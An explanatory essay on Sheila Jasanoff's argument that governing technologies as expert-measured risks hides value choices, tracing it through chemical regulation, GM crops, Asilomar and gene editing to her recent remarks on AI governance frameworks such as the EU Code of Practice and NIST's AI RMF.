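# Sheila Jasanoff's critique of treating AI governance as expert risk assessment

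## Jasanoff's work and the practice of governing AI by risk

Sheila Jasanoff (born 1944) is a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School who studies how democracies use and control science and technology. Since the late 1970s she has examined how governments handle hazardous chemicals, nuclear power and biotechnology. Much of this work criticises treating a technology as a set of risks for experts to measure. Governments and companies now approach artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way, so arguments she first made about pesticides and seeds are now relevant to it too.

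### From environmental law to science and technology studies

Jasanoff spent her childhood in India, studied mathematics at Radcliffe College and linguistics at Bonn and Harvard, and took a law degree at Harvard in 1976. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Curriculum Vitae*, she worked for two years at an environmental law firm in Boston before joining Cornell University in 1978. At Cornell she became the founding chair of a science and technology studies department. She moved in 1998 to Harvard, where she founded and directs the Program on Science, Technology and Society.

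Jasanoff's books examine how institutions use expert knowledge. *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), written with two colleagues, compares regulation in Europe and the United States. *The Fifth Branch* (1990) is about the scientific committees that advise US agencies, and *Science at the Bar* (1995) is about the courts. *Designs on Nature* (2005) again compares Europe and the United States, this time on biotechnology. *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) deals with technology more generally.

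In 2022 she received the Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for research in the humanities and social sciences. In its citation, on the Holberg Prize's *Sheila Jasanoff* page, the committee credits her with much of the vocabulary that scholars use to analyse the politics of science and technology. Thirty years earlier the Society for Risk Analysis gave her its Distinguished Achievement Award, so the profession she criticises has long taken her work seriously.

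### Five terms

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic field that studies how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how these shape and are shaped by law, politics and culture. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *What is STS?* describes two streams of research. One studies science as a social institution, including questions such as what makes a fact credible. The other studies the effects and control of technology, including how societies should measure risks and who should take part in technical decisions. Jasanoff works in both. In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff (1999) observes that, faced with the same facts, Americans fear cancer more than the British do, and the French tolerate nuclear power better than the Germans. STS scholars start from observations like these and look for the reasons in each country's history and political culture,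 without assuming that one public has simply misread the evidence.

Framing is the choice of what a problem is, which determines the questions people ask and the answers that count. In *Technologies of Humility*, an essay proposing ways to make decisions that start from the limits of prediction, Jasanoff (2003) argues that a solution will have the same defects as its framing. She gives the example of a regulator that tests chemicals one at a time. However careful, these tests cannot show what happens to people exposed to several chemicals at once. She adds that few governments have a systematic way to revise a frame once they have adopted it.

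Technocracy is rule by technical experts, or the belief that public questions are best left to them. In lectures at Harvard in 1992, Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, came close to recommending it. Breyer thought regulators were spending heavily on negligible risks, partly because irrational public fears set their agenda. He proposed a prestigious and somewhat independent group inside the executive branch, with broad authority to make risk decisions more uniform and rational. He answered the complaint that this was undemocratic by saying that democracies need authoritative decisions and that people come to trust an organisation that does its job well. Jasanoff objected that people may disagree about what the job is and what counts as doing it well. She also pointed out that administrators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Breyer had praised,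 had learned over time that insulation from the public was a poor way to win its respect.

Co-production is Jasanoff's own thesis, and the Holberg committee singled it out as a central insight of her work. It holds that knowledge about the world and ways of organising society come into being together and shape each other. In *Co-production*, Jasanoff describes these as simultaneous processes through which societies form their understanding of what is and what ought to be. In an interview with Future Earth, *To be inclusive, you need more voices*, she distinguished a weak form of co-production from a strong one. In the weak form, researchers and users work together to produce knowledge that people will accept because they helped to make it. In the strong form, people construct a picture of the world as it is and, at the same time, of the world as they want it to be. Her example was the Intergovernmental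 Panel on Climate Change, a new kind of body that was trying to bring a new kind of problem into the world. On the strong reading, neither the idea of a single global climate problem nor the idea of a global institution to deal with it simply came first, and each supports the other.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared and institutionally supported vision of a desirable future to be reached through science and technology. The standard example comes from Jasanoff and Kim's *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed containment. In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development", and the state built it into its scientific and political practice. The two countries then responded very differently to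 the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit than problem frames and less tied to a particular issue. Companies and expert bodies, as well as states, can hold them. One person's vision of the future becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working to bring it about.

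### How a risk assessment works

In a risk assessment, experts identify a hazard and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Officials then compare the estimate with a threshold and choose controls. Suppose a factory's solvent is getting into the drinking water of a city of one million people.

1. Identify the hazard. Toxicologists find that the solvent can cause cancer, and the agency decides to assess cancer. This is already a choice about what counts as harm. The solvent may also kill fish or lead people to give up on tap water, but neither effect will appear in the result.
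2. Estimate probability and severity. The experts calculate that a lifetime of drinking the water gives the average resident a 2 in 100,000 chance of a cancer they would not otherwise have had. Across the city that means 20 extra cases. Most of this step is measurement, although someone still has to decide whether a treatable cancer should weigh as much as a fatal one.
3. Compare the estimate with a threshold. The agency's limit is 1 in 100,000, or 10 cases, so the water fails by a factor of two. No experiment could have produced that limit. It expresses a judgment about how much harm is acceptable.
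4. Choose controls. A filter that removes 60% of the solvent would bring the figure down to 8 cases, if risk falls in proportion to exposure, and the water would then pass. The agency could instead ban the solvent, which would prevent more cancers and cost the factory more. Here someone must choose who bears the cost and who bears the remaining risk.

Using an average also requires choosing which population to average over. If 12 of the 20 cases fall among the 100,000 people who live beside the factory, those residents can still expect 4.8 cases with the filter in place. That is nearly five times the limit for a group of that size, even though the city as a whole is within the limit. Toxicology cannot determine whether the agency should apply the limit to the city or to the neighbourhood.

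The classic US statement of the procedure is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, published in 1983 by the National Research Council, the policy arm of the National Academy of Sciences. It proposed a largely linear sequence from research through the assessment and characterisation of risk to its management, and it kept technical assessment separate from political management. Jasanoff (2021), in *Back from the Brink*, recounts that US industries had been accusing federal agencies since the late 1970s of letting politics contaminate science, and that the Reagan administration took their side. One demand, which the 1983 report defeated, was for a single central agency to carry out risk assessments for every federal regulator.

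The solvent example suggests that the separation is hard to maintain in practice because value choices enter at the first step, well before the stage labelled management. The Council itself later moved away from a strict division. By the late 1990s it was recommending that agencies combine analysis with public deliberation from the earliest stages and revisit the initial framing as they gained experience, a change that Jasanoff welcomed.

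### Two versions of risk language in AI governance

Governments and developers now conduct much of AI governance in terms of risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) applies that definition to AI much as an environmental agency would apply it to a solvent. The two main versions of this language differ chiefly in the harms they cover.

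The first concerns catastrophic risk: the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Its most detailed official statement is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but EU regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the corresponding duties in the EU's AI Act. The chapter is aimed at developers of the most advanced models, which the EU identified at the time by the amount of computation used in training. The analysis by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the procedure, and the four steps are easy to recognise:

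- Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.
- They test the model, for example by having people attack it deliberately or by measuring how much it helps a person carry out a dangerous task. From this and other evidence they estimate the probability and severity of each risk.
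- They compare the estimates with risk tiers that they fixed in advance.
- If any risk is too high, they add safeguards and repeat the process. They are supposed to release the model only when every risk is at an acceptable level.

The most important choice here comes in the third step, where developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees a benefit in requiring them to set the level beforehand, because a company cannot then quietly relax its standard as a launch date approaches, and because earlier reviews had found that almost no developer had defined a threshold. The public, however, sees little of the reasoning, because developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions.

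Companies write these commitments into safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will assess and reduce severe risks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a framework template that draws mainly on the Code and opens with the headings risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance determination. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, do related technical work. The UK institute has helped develop the "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe enough. One type, the inability argument, is that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause large-scale harm.

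The second version concerns narrower harms that AI in use causes to particular people or groups, such as discrimination, unsafe products or loss of privacy. The EU's AI Act is the main legal example. As the law firm Kennedys describes it, the Act works in tiers, prohibiting some practices, placing stringent requirements on high-risk systems and requiring transparency from certain lower-risk ones. EU lawmakers had to decide which uses of AI belong in each tier, so they made part of the risk assessment in advance for everyone who builds or uses a system.

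The American counterpart, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), is voluntary. It organises the work of a company or public body into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST also acknowledges that metrics may oversimplify and miss differences between affected groups. But the people who bear the risk are often not the people whose objectives it serves, and the framework gives those who bear it no vote on how much to tolerate.

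Political decisions can also change the list of harms. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The revision was still in progress in 2026. It would change the framework's guidance on what organisations should look for, although no new finding about AI systems prompted the instruction.

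The two versions overlap slightly, since the EU Code extends to fundamental rights and NIST advises organisations to halt development where catastrophic risks are present. Both also leave much of the work to the companies that build or deploy AI. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University observes that most current frameworks leave risk management to these companies, and warns of "technocratic practices" that suit their workflows and technical staff but do too little to reduce harm. The essay also cites scholars who think no other arrangement is realistic, because the companies have far more expertise and money than the state. It proposes keeping risk management but widening it, so that outside experts and affected groups take part and the assessment covers the organisation around a model as well as the model. This position has much in common with Jasanoff's,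 but she objects to the earlier decision to describe the problem as one of risk.

Jasanoff argues that when experts govern a technology as a set of risks to measure, choices about values pass as technical findings. The public then debates too little, because this frame has already ruled out many questions. It also debates too late because, as Jasanoff argued in *Governing innovation* (2009), regulation begins only after the important design choices are in place. She developed this argument in books and articles on older technologies. Her record on AI consists mostly of talks and interviews, such as the 2023 keynote "Constitutions 2.0: Self, Sovereignty, and Scale in the Age of AI", the only lecture with AI in its title that she lists under *Media* on her website.

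## How risk assessment turns value choices into technical questions

Jasanoff's objection to risk assessment is about the choice of question and what happens to the concerns that the question leaves out. It would stand even if every calculation were correct. She has described parts of this process in separate works on chemicals, crops and gene editing, and the parts form a sequence.

Experts first narrow the question to hazards they can measure. In her 2003 essay on humility, Jasanoff points out that predictive methods favour well-defined, short-term risks over long-term ones that are hard to specify. Because skilled analysis looks complete, people may mistake a thorough study of a few hazards for a thorough study of the technology. Regulators can only ask about dangers they have thought of. Before the disasters involving dioxin and PCBs, they did not realize they lacked information on the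 long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals.

Officials and scientists give other names to the concerns that risk assessment leaves out. They label worries about who will profit from a technology "ethics" and send them to a committee, often late in the process, when the committee's review mainly serves to reassure the public. They label objections to the technology itself "perception" and treat them as a sign that people have misunderstood the science. In her Holberg Prize lecture, *Democracy in an Unknowable World*, Jasanoff (2022) criticised a newer version of this idea, which holds that human brains handle probability badly and that experts should therefore steer people towards better choices.

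By the time the public has a say, the question is whether to accept a finding. People who object have to do so in the assessment's terms, for instance by disputing an estimate of exposure, which leaves no way to argue that the technology serves no good purpose. Jasanoff describes this as a shift from asking the public which problems matter to asking experts which answers are right.

By this stage the values in the original question are hard to see. US air regulators, for example, work with a "maximally exposed person". Deciding who that is takes social judgment as well as science, but once the phrase is in a rulebook it reads like any other technical term. Even a disaster may not make the values visible again. In 1984 a US-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a gas that killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded by improving its internal accounting and how it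 communicated risk. According to Jasanoff, nobody developed a method for assessing what happens when a company moves a hazardous technology into a very different industrial culture.

The claim about "perception" is the easiest to overstate, as *CRISPR Democracy* does. This 2015 article on gene editing, by Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that studies of technical controversies have repeatedly traced public opposition to different ideas about how to live well rather than to misunderstanding. But a person can wrongly believe that a modified crop is poisonous and also sincerely object to industrial farming. For the argument to hold, it is enough that some of the disagreement would remain after everyone had the facts right.

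### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Jasanoff saw this process from the inside in a World Trade Organization (WTO) case. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina accused the European Union of keeping an illegal moratorium on genetically modified crops. As Jasanoff recounts it, they argued that the crops were commercially successful and that scientific risk assessment had shown them to be safe.

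Five academics, including Jasanoff and her colleague David Winickoff, submitted a brief in support of the EU. They argued that the complaining countries had narrowed the idea of risk too early and made it too technical. They said a full judgment would also consider what happens when one way of farming displaces another, as when industrial agriculture of the kind developed for the American Great Plains replaces small-scale organic farming in Europe. A modified seed might pass every toxicity test and still put an organic farmer out of business if its pollen reached the farmer's fields and customers no longer accepted the harvest as organic.

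Jasanoff says the brief did not noticeably change the WTO's understanding of a "scientific" risk assessment, and the panel ruled against the EU in 2006. She thinks the group would have got nowhere by telling the panel that it was undemocratic to force these crops on reluctant European farmers and consumers. To get a hearing, these critics of the risk frame had to argue within it, presenting their case as a point about the proper scope of risk assessment because the WTO's legal texts recognised that subject.

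The EU later changed its rules, and since 2015 member states have been able to decide for themselves whether farmers may grow modified crops that the EU has authorised. Jasanoff regards this as, in effect, accepting what she calls epistemic subsidiarity. Subsidiarity is the EU principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to take them. In Jasanoff's version, communities may make technological choices that fit their own values, even where a general scientific assessment finds a product safe. The assessment still matters under the EU rule, because an unsafe crop should not be authorised.

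Jasanoff does not claim that the brief led to the new rule, and a direct link is hard to assume because years passed between them. But the rule shows that a legal system can keep a common safety assessment and still allow local refusal. It is less clear which community should have the right to refuse, since a national ban also binds farmers who want to plant the crop. A government could also cite local values when its real aim is to protect its producers from foreign competition, which is one reason trade lawyers tend to insist on scientific evidence.

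### What the scientists at Asilomar left out

Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut trace part of the conflict over crops to a meeting in February 1975, almost thirty years before the WTO case. Leading molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They mainly feared an accident, such as a bacterium carrying a cancer-causing gene escaping from a laboratory and colonising the human gut. They settled on containment, with four levels of physical barriers and three of biological ones, so that research could continue.

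*CRISPR Democracy* lists many topics that the meeting did not cover. The agenda explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity. Participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess or manage those risks reliably. They paid very little attention to long-term ecological effects, and none to patents, industrial-scale production or the consequences for farmers and food supplies. Most participants were American, a few were European, and none came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

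Most of the subjects missing from the discussion at Asilomar came up again once companies began to sell genetically modified crops. In the United States, regulators approved planting with little public notice, and activists had to sue to make them meet existing duties such as preparing environmental impact statements. Elsewhere, protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts and governments restricted imports. The authors see the whole controversy, including the WTO case, as citizens reopening the questions that had been closed at Asilomar.

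Many scientists nevertheless remember the meeting as a triumph. Its model of scientific self-regulation has kept enough prestige that AI researchers returned to Asilomar in 2017 to draw up the Asilomar AI Principles. Paul Berg, one of the organisers in 1975, later wrote that the meeting had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her co-authors reject two assumptions in that phrase: that scientists have a right to push research to its limits, and that danger to health is the only good reason for restraint.

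They also dispute that Asilomar won the public's trust. Biologists later had to accept further oversight, including a programme on the ethical and social implications of the Human Genome Project and special committees for stem cell research. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025), published on the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-regulation may secure acquiescence, and autonomy for scientists, in the short run, but has eventually produced distrust.

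This history shows what Asilomar left out more convincingly than it shows what the omissions caused. The authors acknowledge that medical biotechnology, which grew from the same meeting, was more politically accepted than modified crops. Americans have also eaten modified crops for decades with much less protest than Europeans. A narrow agenda therefore cannot fully explain the opposition to modified crops, and Jasanoff's own comparative work would suggest also looking at differences in national political culture. The authors do not say that containment failed, and the scientists may have handled the hazard they chose to discuss well.

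### Gene editing and the academies

The question of precedent became urgent in 2015, when biologists had CRISPR, a cheap and precise new tool for editing DNA. A group that included Berg proposed a moratorium on changes that future generations would inherit. *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, a reply by Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha in the *Guardian*, argued that a pause called by experts was no substitute for a wider public debate. According to the *Editor's Journal* of *Issues in Science and Technology*, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China then organised an international summit for that December, which became controversial before it took place.

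*CRISPR Democracy*, which was part of that controversy, argues that the debate should cover who will be able to afford the new treatments. Insulin was the first major medical product of recombinant DNA, and 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it. The paper also argues that refusal should be a real option. In 2011, thirteen members of Germany's national Ethics Council would have allowed genetic testing of embryos before implantation under strict conditions, but eleven recommended a complete ban. The paper treats the minority's position as a legitimate judgment about technology, and argues that if an assessment rules out such a judgment in advance, opponents are left with dissent and frustration.

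In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. The academies responded by forming an international commission. It had 18 members from 10 countries, according to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020). In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) called this approach premature. They argued that countries regulate biology in very different ways, and that letting one commission set the global agenda raises the question of whom it represents and who chose its frame. They proposed that scientists continuously reflect on their own practices, together with scholars from other fields and public representatives of varied social, political and religious backgrounds.

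In a March 2019 *Statement on call for moratorium*, signed by Victor Dzau of the US National Academy of Medicine, the academies recognised a need for "broad societal consensus" before any decision to go ahead. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Genome-Edited Babies* reports that the commission's original task was to work out the requirements for heritable editing "should society conclude such applications are acceptable". The commission therefore studied how to do it and left society to decide at some other time whether to do it. In 2020 it concluded that the technique was not yet safe and effective enough to try. That conclusion could change as the technique improves, but improvements would not answer people who object to redesigning descendants at all.

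The academies later revised the remit to refer to what "a country" might conclude, which the Center for Genetics and Society took as a sign that they had given up on global governance. The new wording is also awkward for Jasanoff. Letting each country decide is close to her principle of epistemic subsidiarity, yet *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the human genome belongs to the whole species and that decisions about it must be accountable to humanity. Her principle works best when a choice mostly affects the people who make it. That is roughly true of deciding which crops to plant, but people will carry inherited changes to the genome across borders.

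### Technologies of humility

In 2003, Jasanoff had already proposed "technologies of humility" as a general remedy, to be used alongside risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling. She calls these existing methods "technologies of hubris" because governments use them to show that they are in control even where much is uncertain. She builds the technologies of humility around four questions, each of which is meant to counter a different way that risk assessment narrows the issues.

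- What is the purpose? This question is about framing, and it reopens the decision to study only the measurable hazards. If officials believe that violence is genetic, for example, they may stop looking for social causes that they could do something about. Asking about purpose early lets people object that the officials are working on the wrong problem.
- Who will be hurt? Assessors usually group people by physical traits, such as age or genetic susceptibility, and then add up the numbers. The totals hide vulnerability that comes from a person's history, surroundings or social ties. Jasanoff wants people at risk to take part in analysing their own vulnerability, instead of appearing only as statistics in an expert's report.
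- Who benefits? Questions of distribution are the ones that officials tend to file under ethics and postpone. Europe briefly considered a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, a review of its social and economic impact, and then dropped the idea. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had arguably had the duty to study such effects. Jasanoff would have experts, officials and citizens discuss them while research is still at an early stage.
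- How can we know? This question, which she calls learning, keeps a finding from becoming final. The people in charge and the people who were harmed may explain the same failure in different ways, and she suggests that societies compare these explanations before settling on a single cause.

Jasanoff does not believe that more participation will achieve all this by itself. It may come too late to affect the main options, or take place on terms that experts have already fixed. Openness can also make a dispute worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby used a spending bill to require public access to government-funded research. He wanted the data from a Harvard air pollution study that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to justify a strict new standard. Jasanoff thinks this kind of participation becomes a way to attack scientific findings on political grounds.

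The essay is less helpful about what to do when people's answers to the four questions conflict. Jasanoff acknowledges that her proposals have "untested force" and can at best provide starting points for debate.

### The problem of who knows what

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans had recently argued that STS as a whole had a gap of this kind. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they agree that governments should not leave technical decisions to accredited experts alone. They credit STS with establishing this and so solving what they call the problem of legitimacy. But they argue that in doing so, STS scholars created a "problem of extension". The scholars had blurred the line between experts and the public so thoroughly that they could no longer say where participation should stop, or why anyone's advice on a technical matter deserved special weight. Politicians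 need an answer because they usually have to act before scientists agree.

Collins and Evans propose treating expertise as real and acquired mainly through experience. One of their cases, taken from the sociologist Brian Wynne, is the sheep farmers of Cumbria in northern England. On this view, farmers with specialist knowledge of their land and animals count as experts, with or without a certificate, while scientists who comment on a field outside their own count as ordinary citizens. Experts have a claim to take part in the technical side of a decision, and everyone with a stake in it has a claim to take part in the political side. Depending on the case, this can increase or reduce public involvement.

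They acknowledge that they support the authority of specialists over highly specialised science partly because "this is the kind of society we like". They also concede that experts making pronouncements behind closed doors were still the more pressing problem in practice.

Jasanoff replied in the same journal in June 2003 with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. Her essay on humility, from the same year, shows where she disagrees with Collins and Evans. She values participation because it can bring in purposes and criticisms that the experts' frame excludes, and people can contribute those without any technical skill. She also doubts that anyone can separate the technical side of a decision from the political side as neatly as Collins and Evans would like. In her earlier study of US advisory committees, the members had to define things such as "fine" particles in the air, and their definitions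 were both scientific and social. The members' credibility depended more on their openness and accountability than on the approval of other scientists.

The argument returned in 2017, when commentators were worrying about "post-truth" politics. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, wrote that STS clearly resonated with post-truth politics, whether or not it had helped to cause it. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, thought the label misleading because it implies a past in which facts and values were separate.

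Collins and Evans are right that having a stake in a decision does not make a person knowledgeable about it, and that anyone who defends wider participation needs some way to tell sound factual claims from unsound ones. Jasanoff is also right that somebody has to set the question before anyone can pick the relevant experts, and that knowing the answer to a question gives no special right to set it. For modified maize, plant scientists and experienced farmers are the people to ask how far the pollen travels, but everyone who lives in a region should help decide whether it keeps its small organic farms.

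The hard cases involve both facts and values. Deciding how much stray pollen counts as harm to an organic crop, for example, requires measurements and a view of what organic farming is for. Neither side explains who should have the last word in such cases. Jasanoff came closest in her Holberg lecture, where she suggested that citizens ask of any public fact who claims to know it, on what evidence, and subject to what oversight. Asking these questions would expose careless or self-interested claims, but it would not help much in choosing between two careful claims that rest on different ideas of harm.

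## What Jasanoff has said about AI

Jasanoff has commented on AI mostly in talks and interviews, so her views on it are less developed than her views on crops or gene editing. The fullest record is an April 2024 Harvard Gazette podcast, *Is AI friend or foe?*, in which she talked with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. She made her older argument about who sets the question, this time about AI, and said more than before about money and speed.

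### Vague threats and specific promises

The host began by asking what was so frightening about AI. Jasanoff answered that, after decades of studying risk, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". She said the media and fiction kept linking AI with extinction but rarely explained how AI would cause it. She wondered whether people imagined AI systems taking control of nuclear arsenals, or AI displacing the human capacity to think. The promises made about AI were much more specific, and this imbalance troubled her.

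Her two examples would need very different responses. A government can keep AI out of the launch procedure for nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check that it has. A slow decline in people's capacity to think is much harder to test for, and an assessment designed around sudden disasters would probably miss it. Until someone describes how a harm would happen, it is hard to know which safeguard to build or who should pay for it.

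The other guests gave examples of specific promises. Murphy described hospitals that use AI to identify the patients most likely to be readmitted, and Wattenberg knew junior programmers who asked ChatGPT to explain their colleagues' code. The contrast between specific promises and vague risks is weaker for the grandest promises, since a forecast of universal prosperity is no more detailed than a forecast of extinction. Official documents have also become more exact about risks since Jasanoff spoke. The EU's Code of Practice now lists specific ones, although naming "loss of control" as a category does not explain how it would happen.

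### Brakes and accelerators

Wattenberg compared AI with the steam engine. People worried about early engines blowing up, but industrialisation also brought dangers that were very hard to foresee, from factory conditions to nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer. He concluded that people should watch closely what AI does. Jasanoff agreed and asked who would be responsible for watching. As an environmental lawyer, she had seen that society chronically fails to pay for monitoring. Society invested in managing waste much later than in production, and only after disasters such as the contamination around nuclear weapons plants.

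Jasanoff thought that promise tends to drown out fear, "at least in America", where people take pride in being a nation of risk-takers. She said they invest in the accelerator and neglect the brakes, which are less exciting. This seems to conflict with her remark that talk of extinction is common, but she seems to have meant that frightening talk leads to little spending. She gave no figures for what anyone spends on monitoring AI.

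Wattenberg found the metaphor too narrow. He said a safe driver also needs a clear view, a speedometer, warning lights and an airbag, and asked what economic cushion might serve as the airbag for AI. In his own research, he tries to provide some of these instruments by studying what happens inside neural networks and how they affect the world. Jasanoff largely agreed, but said that society does not give careful analysis the same resources as "move quickly and break things".

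Jasanoff made both arguments while accepting that AI could do harm. She expected "bad surprises" as well as good ones and asked whether the world was asleep at the wheel. She wanted people to describe the dangers more precisely and to spend more on watching for them.

### Starting with the society people want

Murphy and Wattenberg praised Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard scheme that adds ethics modules, developed with philosophers, to computer science courses. Jasanoff was doubtful, and recalled a discussion from when nanotechnology was new about creating a "nanoethics" on the model of bioethics. A sceptic asked whether anyone knew of a single case where bioethicists had told researchers to stop, and nobody answered. Jasanoff objected to making ethics an "add-on", where people take the technology as given and then imagine the problems it might cause. She would first ask what a good society needs,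 and then where the technology helps or hurts.

The anecdote is weaker than the argument. Jasanoff herself had cited the German Ethics Council members who opposed embryo testing. Their opposition shows that people whose job is to consider ethics sometimes say no, even if the majority disagrees. Starting with purposes is harder for AI than for a seed, because a company may sell the same model for homework, medical advice and programming, and no community could settle all those purposes in advance. Her approach works better for a particular use of AI.

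Murphy designs algorithms that learn about people with a health condition and send them suggestions, and her team watches for signs that the suggestions are becoming a burden. Jasanoff admired this work and disagreed when Murphy called it "low-level", but she objected to the framing. She asked whether a country with an obesity problem should only nudge patients towards healthier food, or should also discuss how Lunchables, a brand of packaged meals for children, get into the lunchbox. An algorithm could treat every patient well while the food industry stayed out of the discussion.

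When the host then asked about regulation as something beyond ethics, Jasanoff rejected the distinction, saying that regulation expresses "a population's collective values" about where a society should and should not go. If she is right, companies that set their own limits on acceptable risk are making moral choices for other people, even if their documents look technical. She also wanted to know who provides the venture capital and whose ideas about the future it promotes.

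Wattenberg mentioned a study in which ChatGPT improved the work of less skilled people more than that of highly skilled people. He thought this might reduce inequality, though he was unsure whether the finding would hold up. Jasanoff replied that it might instead let employers replace the less skilled workers. She gave the example of machine looms, which displaced workers at the lower end of the scale, and said that now mainly the very rich can afford hand-woven silk. The study could not settle this disagreement because it measured how well people worked, and the effect on inequality depends on what employers do next.

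Jasanoff favoured an "experimental, playful relationship" with AI, provided that users also ask who owns a system, what happens to their data, and who might lose resources to its promised benefits.

### What kind of intelligence, and how fast

On 31 March 2023, Jasanoff gave the keynote at a University of Chicago event on AI and democracy. According to UChicago News' *How do we define human rights in the age of A.I.?*, she said that most people fixate on the "A" in AI and neglect the "I". She asked whether this intelligence was individualist or communitarian, hierarchical or egalitarian. People value many kinds of intelligence in one another, such as a good memory for faces, but AI development favours some kinds over others. She spoke of "political economies of intelligence" because money influences which kinds are favoured.

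At the same event, the law professor Aziz Huq said that agencies responsible for health, safety and tax had adopted little AI, while the police had money to spend and few legal constraints. His example was ShotSpotter, a costly system for locating gunshots, which the Chicago police had adopted and which had shown little or no effect on crime.

Money does not fully explain which abilities AI systems have, however. When Jasanoff returned to the subject in the Harvard Gazette podcast, Wattenberg pointed out that some things turn out to be technically easy and others expensive, whatever the developers want. Hollywood films had led people to expect that the first big breakthroughs would be mathematical and literal, but striking images and humour came early.

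In Chicago Jasanoff also warned against assuming that technological progress is always linear, good and necessary, or that faster is better. Technology companies and finance reward speed, but science and medicine often rely on knowledge that accumulates slowly. She recommended "deliberate slowness" both in developing technology and in political debate. She did not explain how to decide when the benefits of slowness outweigh the harm, which can be serious for a patient waiting for a treatment.

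In the second of her Clarendon Law Lectures at Oxford in November 2025, Jasanoff addressed a common argument for self-regulation, that the law cannot keep up with technology. The digital sphere was one of her examples. The abstract in the University of Oxford's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* (2025) instead attributes the lag to ideas of progress within the law itself, which justify more or less deference to science and technology. On this view, the law is slow partly because legislators and judges have chosen to hold back.

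She also said in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* in August 2026 that technologies seem to move too fast for anyone to take stock, partly because society has put innovation ahead of the greater good. She added that it is "never too late" to think carefully about the direction of change. This is more hopeful than her earlier argument that regulation begins only after the important design choices are in place. How much hope is justified depends on whether people can still reverse those choices. A company can change a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

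### Constitutional questions across borders

Jasanoff gave her most ambitious talk on the subject in Johannesburg in November 2023. The abstract in the Holberg Prize's *Constitutions 2.0* proposes that the circulation of knowledge and technology now defines a new era of globalism. It describes changes in the boundaries of the self, the timing of political action, and the relation between knowledge and power, and states that these changes require "new forms of constitutional thinking at a transnational level".

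"Constitutional" seems to refer broadly here to the basic rules, written or unwritten, about who has rights and who may exercise power over whom. AI raises such questions because the people who develop a system and the people who live with its effects often have different governments. A South African who uses an American chatbot has no vote for the legislators who regulate its developer. The abstract mentions this tension between the "originators" and the "subjects" of innovation, and a search for other visions of progress, especially from the Global South. Jasanoff's third Clarendon lecture was about the boundaries of the self. Its University of Oxford abstract includes the question of what about human integrity needs protection from digital intrusion and extraction.

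The Johannesburg abstract does not name an institution that could adopt or enforce transnational rules. Such rules could also conflict with Jasanoff's principle of epistemic subsidiarity. They could allow local refusal, as EU rules do for genetically modified crops, but a region can keep a crop out of its fields more easily than keep its residents from using an online service.

### The Harvard programme's events

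Jasanoff's Harvard STS Program has used stronger language about AI than she has in interviews. In the abstract for its *Conference on AI & Democracy*, held from 30 November to 2 December 2023, the programme objected that technology industry leaders were dominating the public conversation and insisting that regulation was "mostly a matter for technical experts". It also argued that the push for innovation and global industry dominance had closed off wider debate, and it called for a "people's movement" to bring AI under democratic control.

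Jasanoff organised the conference with two students, Nicole Bassoff and Aishani Aatresh, in partnership with Bill de Blasio, the former mayor of New York. According to the Harvard STS Program's *2023 Newsletter* (2023), about 300 people attended. The leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and the Teamsters union spoke on the first panel, which was devoted to labour. Later speakers included Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Jasanoff moderated the panel on competition and security.

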